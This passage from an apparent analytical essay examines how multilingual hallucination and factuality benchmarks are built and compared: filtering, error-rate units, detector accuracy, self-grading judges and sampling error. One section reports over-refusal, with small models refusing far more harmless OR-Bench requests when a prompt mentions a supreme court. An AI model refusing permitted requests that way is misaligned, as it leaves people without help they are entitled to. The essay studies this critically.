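The Swedish study can't show whether models admit ignorance less often in Swedish, because it required them to pick an option. It also counted unfinished or malformed responses as wrong, so a low score may not reflect a lack of knowledge. For example, training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to English questions lowered its Swedish score from 23.5% to 14.5%, mainly because it didn't finish 54% of its responses. Adding Swedish questions to the training raised the score to 52.0%.

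In the study, GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning failed to answer 41.0% of the questions correctly in English and 49.4% in Swedish. It would have to decline about 8% of the questions in Swedish to keep its wrong answers at the English level. Both failure rates would presumably be higher with short written answers, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

*HealMed* reports refusal rates for open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of them overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. If each language has 400 questions, as English does, that is six refusals in Swahili and eight in Zulu, out of about 16 in all. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o's pattern is the opposite of Llama 3.1-70B's on the Korean test, where Llama declined far more often in English. But GPT-4o's differences between languages are tiny, and some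 of the refusals may reflect OpenAI's policies rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Legal context in a prompt can increase such policy refusals by different amounts in different languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small open models with prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that can look harmful. Opening the prompt with a reference to a supreme court raised Llama 3.1-8B's average refusal rate from about 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German. For Apertus, the effect was stronger in French than in English but much weaker in German. Qwen 3 hardly refused anything in French or German.

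Language and field interact here. If Llama refused to answer questions about crime on a legal test in French, those refusals would count as not attempted, as DeepSeek-R1's did on Chinese SimpleQA. Llama could then seem better at declining questions it can't answer correctly, when it was only refusing more often to discuss crime.

### Medicine travels better than law

A medical question usually keeps its answer when translated, because a drug has the same effect on a Swedish patient as on an American one. But units and treatment guidelines can differ between countries, and some medical knowledge is local. The 300 Persian medical questions in *FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025) include some on traditional Iranian medicine and herbal remedies. The test also has 300 legal questions, written mainly from the text of Iran's current laws.

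| Fully correct (%) | Questions | Of these, short-answer | Llama 3-70B | PersianMind | Dorna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine and health | 150 | 30 | 57 | 21 | 33 |
| Complementary medicine | 100 | 30 | 27 | 13 | 22 |
| Emergency medicine | 50 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Iran's constitution | 100 | 0 | 54 | 46 | 18 |
| Other Iranian law | 200 | 30 | 40 | 21 | 16 |

All three models did worse on complementary medicine than on general medicine, perhaps because they have learned less about local remedies. With scores weighted by the number of questions, Llama got about 45% of the legal questions right and 40% of the medical ones, PersianMind also did better on law, and Dorna did better on medicine, so law was not clearly harder than medicine. The two Persian models did no better than Llama on Iranian law.

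The comparison between fields isn't fair, since 70% of the legal questions are multiple-choice but only 53% of the medical ones are. The team also tried to choose questions that would be hard for Llama, which may be why it got only seven of the 50 emergency questions right. A correct choice also doesn't prove that a model understands the subject. When Shamsfard and colleagues asked the model for its reasons on 100 questions from the full test, it failed to fully justify its correct choice in 43% of cases.

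The test has no English version of its questions, so it can't separate the effect of language from the effect of field. It also grades answers only as correct, partly correct or wrong, with no separate grade for declining to answer.

Even with an English version of the questions, the legal results would need careful interpretation. A translated question about Iran's labour law would show whether a model can recall that fact more easily in English, but not how well it serves an English lawyer, who would ask about English law. A question about English law would change both the language and the legal system, so it would not isolate the effect of language.

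A legal version of the four-part test would therefore vary the language and the legal system separately, by asking about both Iranian and English law in both Persian and English. Countries with several official languages are a simpler place to start. Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, and all three versions are equally binding. Asking about the same Swiss law in German and French would change the language but keep the legal system fixed. To change the legal system instead, the test could ask about Swiss and Austrian law in German.

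## How far can rates from different tests be compared?

If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong on one test and 60% on another, the second test may be in a language the model handles badly or on a subject it knows less about. But a gap of that size can also come from the choice of questions, what the rate counts, the grading or chance.

### Filtering out easy questions

Test builders deliberately raise error rates by discarding easy questions, so that better models have room to score higher. Suppose a team writes 100 questions and a model answers 60 correctly. The team then tests three other models and removes the 33 questions that all four answered correctly. The first model is left with 27 right answers out of 67, so its error rate has risen from 40% to about 60%, although neither the model nor the language has changed.

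The filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Suppose a fifth model, not used in the filter, got 60 of the original 100 questions right. It probably missed a few of the 33 removed questions, say five, so it keeps 32 right answers out of 67 and its error rate rises from 40% to 52%. A filter model with the same original score loses 33 right answers, so its error rate rises to 60%, eight points higher than the fifth model's.

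Removing a third of the questions is realistic. Chinese SimpleQA lost 37% of its draft questions in this way. GPT-4o, one of the models in the filter, failed to answer 40.7% of the final questions correctly. If the removed questions, all of which it had got right, were put back, that figure would be about 26%. (This assumes that it would have done equally well on the questions that later checks removed.)

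In ChineseSimpleVQA, the test with pictures, the filter cut 10,018 questions to 6,116. Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max as the filter, then ranked them alongside 31 other models. o1-preview, which wasn't in the filter, came first on the knowledge questions with 68.8% correct, 2.6 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini would have led without the filter if o1-preview had missed more than about 4% of the removed questions, assuming the later human selection favoured neither model.

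The best-known tests treat easy questions differently.

| Test | Models in the filter | Treatment of easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Four OpenAI models | Writers could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong |
| Chinese SimpleQA | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4-Plus | The team removed questions that all four got right |
| MSQA | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao | Reviewers could revise, replace or relabel questions that the models often got right |

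SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA both keep only questions that at least one model answered incorrectly, but they apply this rule differently. SimpleQA's writers saw the models' responses while drafting and could rework a question until a model failed, which probably produces harder questions than Chinese SimpleQA's method of deleting easy ones from a finished list. SimpleQA's filter also puts only OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, whereas Chinese SimpleQA's spreads the disadvantage across models from four developers.

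The effect of MSQA's filter is impossible to estimate because people made the final decisions and Chen and colleagues don't report how many questions were changed. The team also encouraged question writers to try their drafts on commercial models before submitting them, so some easy questions probably never reached the filter.

GPT-4o got 95% of the general Chinese questions in KoLasSimpleQA right but only 59% of those in Chinese SimpleQA, partly because KoLasSimpleQA has no such filter.

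In a multilingual test, filtering can also understate differences between languages, because it removes more questions in the languages in which models do best. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 English questions and 45 of 100 Thai questions correctly. If the filter removes 40 of the English questions the model got right and 10 of the Thai ones, its score becomes 50% in English and 39% in Thai, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 11.

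### Three studies of longer answers

A short answer gets a single grade, so the error rate is the share of questions answered wrongly. A longer answer can mix true and false statements, so researchers have to decide whether to count false words, false statements or answers with at least one error. If a model writes 300 words in English and 100 in Sindhi, and a tenth of the words are false in each, the rate per word is the same, but the English reader gets three times as many false words.

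Three studies of longer answers seem to disagree about whether models hallucinate more in languages with less text online. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found no such pattern in 30 languages. They tested eleven open models with up to nine billion parameters on 51,133 questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles in each language. A detector built on Llama 3 8B compared each answer with the article and marked the false tokens.

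The share of false tokens was unrelated to how much text a language has online, measured by its share of a large web archive and its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest share of false tokens, 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.8%. But the models wrote longer answers in languages with more text online, so those answers contained more false tokens in total.

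Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite. Their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives the model a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, and a detector marks any part of the answer that the passage doesn't support. They report results for five models in four languages, including these two.

| Rate (%) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
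| Qwen3-0.6B: false tokens | 3 | 9 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B: answers with a false token | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B: false tokens | 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B: answers with a false token | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

These rates measure whether a model sticks to a text it is given, so they are weak evidence of what it has learned. A model may do badly in Icelandic because it misreads the passage.

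*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) is the oldest of the three studies, and developers have since replaced the six models it tested. The researchers asked the models for biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. A language model then split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The next table covers biographies requested in the same language they were to be written in, and its last column is calculated from the averages.

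| Text available in the language | Supported by English Wikipedia (%) | Supported by Wikipedia in the same language (%) | Facts per biography | Facts English Wikipedia didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 70.3 | 82 | about 23 |
| High (such as Spanish) | 69.3 | 58.5 | 73 | about 22 |
| Medium (such as Hindi) | 61.3 | 47.8 | 59 | about 23 |
| Low (such as Swahili) | 47.6 | 44.4 | 34 | about 18 |

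The share of unsupported facts nearly doubles from English to the low group, but their number per biography falls slightly. A reader of the Swahili biography sees fewer false statements than a reader of the English one, but has less reason to trust each one.

The same answers can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the unit used for the rate. But the choice of unit doesn't explain why the 30-language study and MultiWikiQHalluA disagree, since both report rates per token. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Icelandic had the highest rates for both the smallest and the largest model in MultiWikiQHalluA.

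Differences in the questions are a more likely cause. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, most of them internationally famous and many American. In the 30-language study, each language had questions from its own Wikipedia, and the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones. MultiWikiQHalluA covers too few languages to establish a general pattern, and Icelandic could be an exception, as Hebrew may be in the 30-language study.

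### How accurate are the detectors?

All three studies rely on a model to find the errors, and it may work worse in some languages than in others. Ul Islam and colleagues try to correct for this. If a detector flags *H* of *N* tokens, a share *P* of the flagged tokens are really false, and it catches a share *R* of all the false tokens, the estimated rate is

P × H / (R × N)

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with precision (*P*) at 60% and recall (*R*) at 80%. The estimated hallucination rate is then 7.5%. If the detector in fact catches only 40% of the false tokens in Sindhi, the true rate is 15%, and Sindhi no longer appears to have a low hallucination rate.

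For 25 of the 30 languages, *P* and *R* come from texts in which GPT-4 inserted and labelled the errors. Such errors are easier to find. On German texts, the detector's F1 score, which combines *P* and *R*, was 89.5 with GPT-4's labels and 65.0 with human labels. The researchers argue that only the ratio of *P* to *R* matters, and the two kinds of label gave similar hallucination rates (correlation 0.83). But they could check this only in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which all have plenty of text online.

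Thoresen and Smart make no such correction. Their detector classified about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, again on artificial errors, and they give no figure for Icelandic or English. A detector that misjudges one token in ten could easily distort rates of 5% or 7%. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates in lower-resource languages, and that models split words in those languages into more tokens. This splitting affects the share of answers with an error more than the share of false tokens, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm, while true and false words are both split into more tokens.

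Chataigner and colleagues used Mistral 7B to check the facts. Its scores were off by 9 to 11 percentage points when compared with existing human labels on English biographies, and they admit that it is inaccurate to assume it performs equally well in other languages. The scores also depend on the reference text. In the high and medium groups, checking the same biographies against Wikipedia in their own language lowered the scores by 11 to 14 points.

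When they used English Wikipedia, however, they first translated the biographies into English, so Mistral did not judge any facts in Swahili. Translation errors could explain some of the gap between English and the low group, but probably not all 24 points. The biographies are therefore better evidence of a language gap than MultiWikiQHalluA, and the Sindhi result is too uncertain to outweigh them.

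Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested another kind of detector, which looks for signs of error inside the model or compares repeated answers. They translated short factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and tested four open models. The table gives averages for questions about capitals, such as the seat of Irion County, Texas. The detector score is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error rating than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%.

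| Approximate average (%) | English | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 77 | 28 | 26 |
| Detector trained in the same language | 80 | 71 | 70 |
| Detector trained only in English | 80 | 56 | 52 |

The detector lost much less accuracy than the models did when it was trained in the language being tested. It was barely better than guessing on Urdu when it was trained only in English. This is mildly reassuring about the detectors in the 30-language study and MultiWikiQHalluA, because they had training data in every language they covered, although much of it was translated or artificial.

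A detector can score well and still estimate the hallucination rate badly, because the score measures whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. It could rank answers equally well in English and Urdu but flag twice as many right answers in Urdu, if the cut-off that works in English is too low for Urdu.

### Judges outside English

Short-answer tests depend on judges in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded MSQA and came first on it. Chen and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 200 responses from each of three models. The grades agreed on 98.0% of Gemini's own responses, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's and 97.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

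Favouritism is therefore very unlikely to explain Gemini's first place. Gemini's accuracy was 12.8 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the runner-up. If that lead had come entirely from wrong answers that the judge accepted, the check should have found about 26 mistakes among Gemini's 200 responses, but it found four. The check could have missed a bias of a point or two, however, and many of the lower-ranked models are that close together.

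Agreement ranged from 95.5% in Malay to 100% in Thai. Each language had only 66 or 67 responses, so the gap amounts to three grades and doesn't show that the judge is worse at Malay.

On the Persian test TARAZ, GPT-5 also graded its own responses, and the check found no sign of favouritism there either. It agreed with the human majority 82% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 80% to 86% of the time. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that GPT-5 rejected nine answers that the majority accepted and accepted three that the majority rejected. These disagreements partly cancel out, so GPT-5's own grades would put its score about nine points below the human one, although with only 12 disagreements the imbalance could be chance.

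Automatic matching, which looks for the reference answer in the response, can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. Datta and colleagues found that it gave the right grade in over 95% of the English cases they checked and over 88% of those in other languages. "Mertzon", the answer to the Irion County question, can be spelled several ways in Bengali script, but a strict match accepts only one. Some of the fall in accuracy in the table above may therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong for their spelling.

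Changing the judge affects error rates more than rankings. When Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the judge with Gemini 1.5 Pro and then with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models they compared kept the same order. The order of models also stayed the same on Chinese SimpleQA, although one model's score varied by 14 points between judges.

### The number of questions

Even with a perfect judge, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a true rate *p* and *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about

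1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Several languages in MSQA have about 80 questions each. If the true rate in one of them is 60%, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 49% to 71%. The margin for the difference between two such languages is about 15 points.

Hallucination rates are even less certain, because they leave out the questions a model got right. If a model gets 60% of 80 questions right, its hallucination rate is calculated from only the other 32. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 17 points.

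Asking every question five times reduces the effect of variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from which questions the team chose. A model that doesn't know a Malay burial custom will usually get that question wrong all five times. Treating the 400 responses from five runs on 80 questions as answers to 400 separate questions would therefore suggest a margin of five points, which is too small.

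Chen and colleagues measured how much scores vary from run to run and with the choice of questions, using an earlier set of 15 models. A model's total score had a standard deviation of only 0.83 points between runs, which averaging five runs reduces to about 0.4. When they accounted for the choice of questions, the margin averaged 2.45 points for the whole test. That corresponds to about nine points for a language with 80 questions, not much smaller than the 11 points for a single run.

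Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because an unusually hard set affects both. Suppose both models take the same 80 questions, and only model A answers ten of them correctly while only model B answers another four correctly. The questions on which they agree don't affect the difference, so A leads by 7.5 points. The margin of error is about nine points, compared with 15 if each model had taken a different set. Comparing one model's results on a set of questions and their translations is more precise for the same reason, but comparing its results on native questions in two languages is not. To detect a five-point difference between two languages with native questions, a test would need about 740 questions in each, while MSQA has between 80 and 151.
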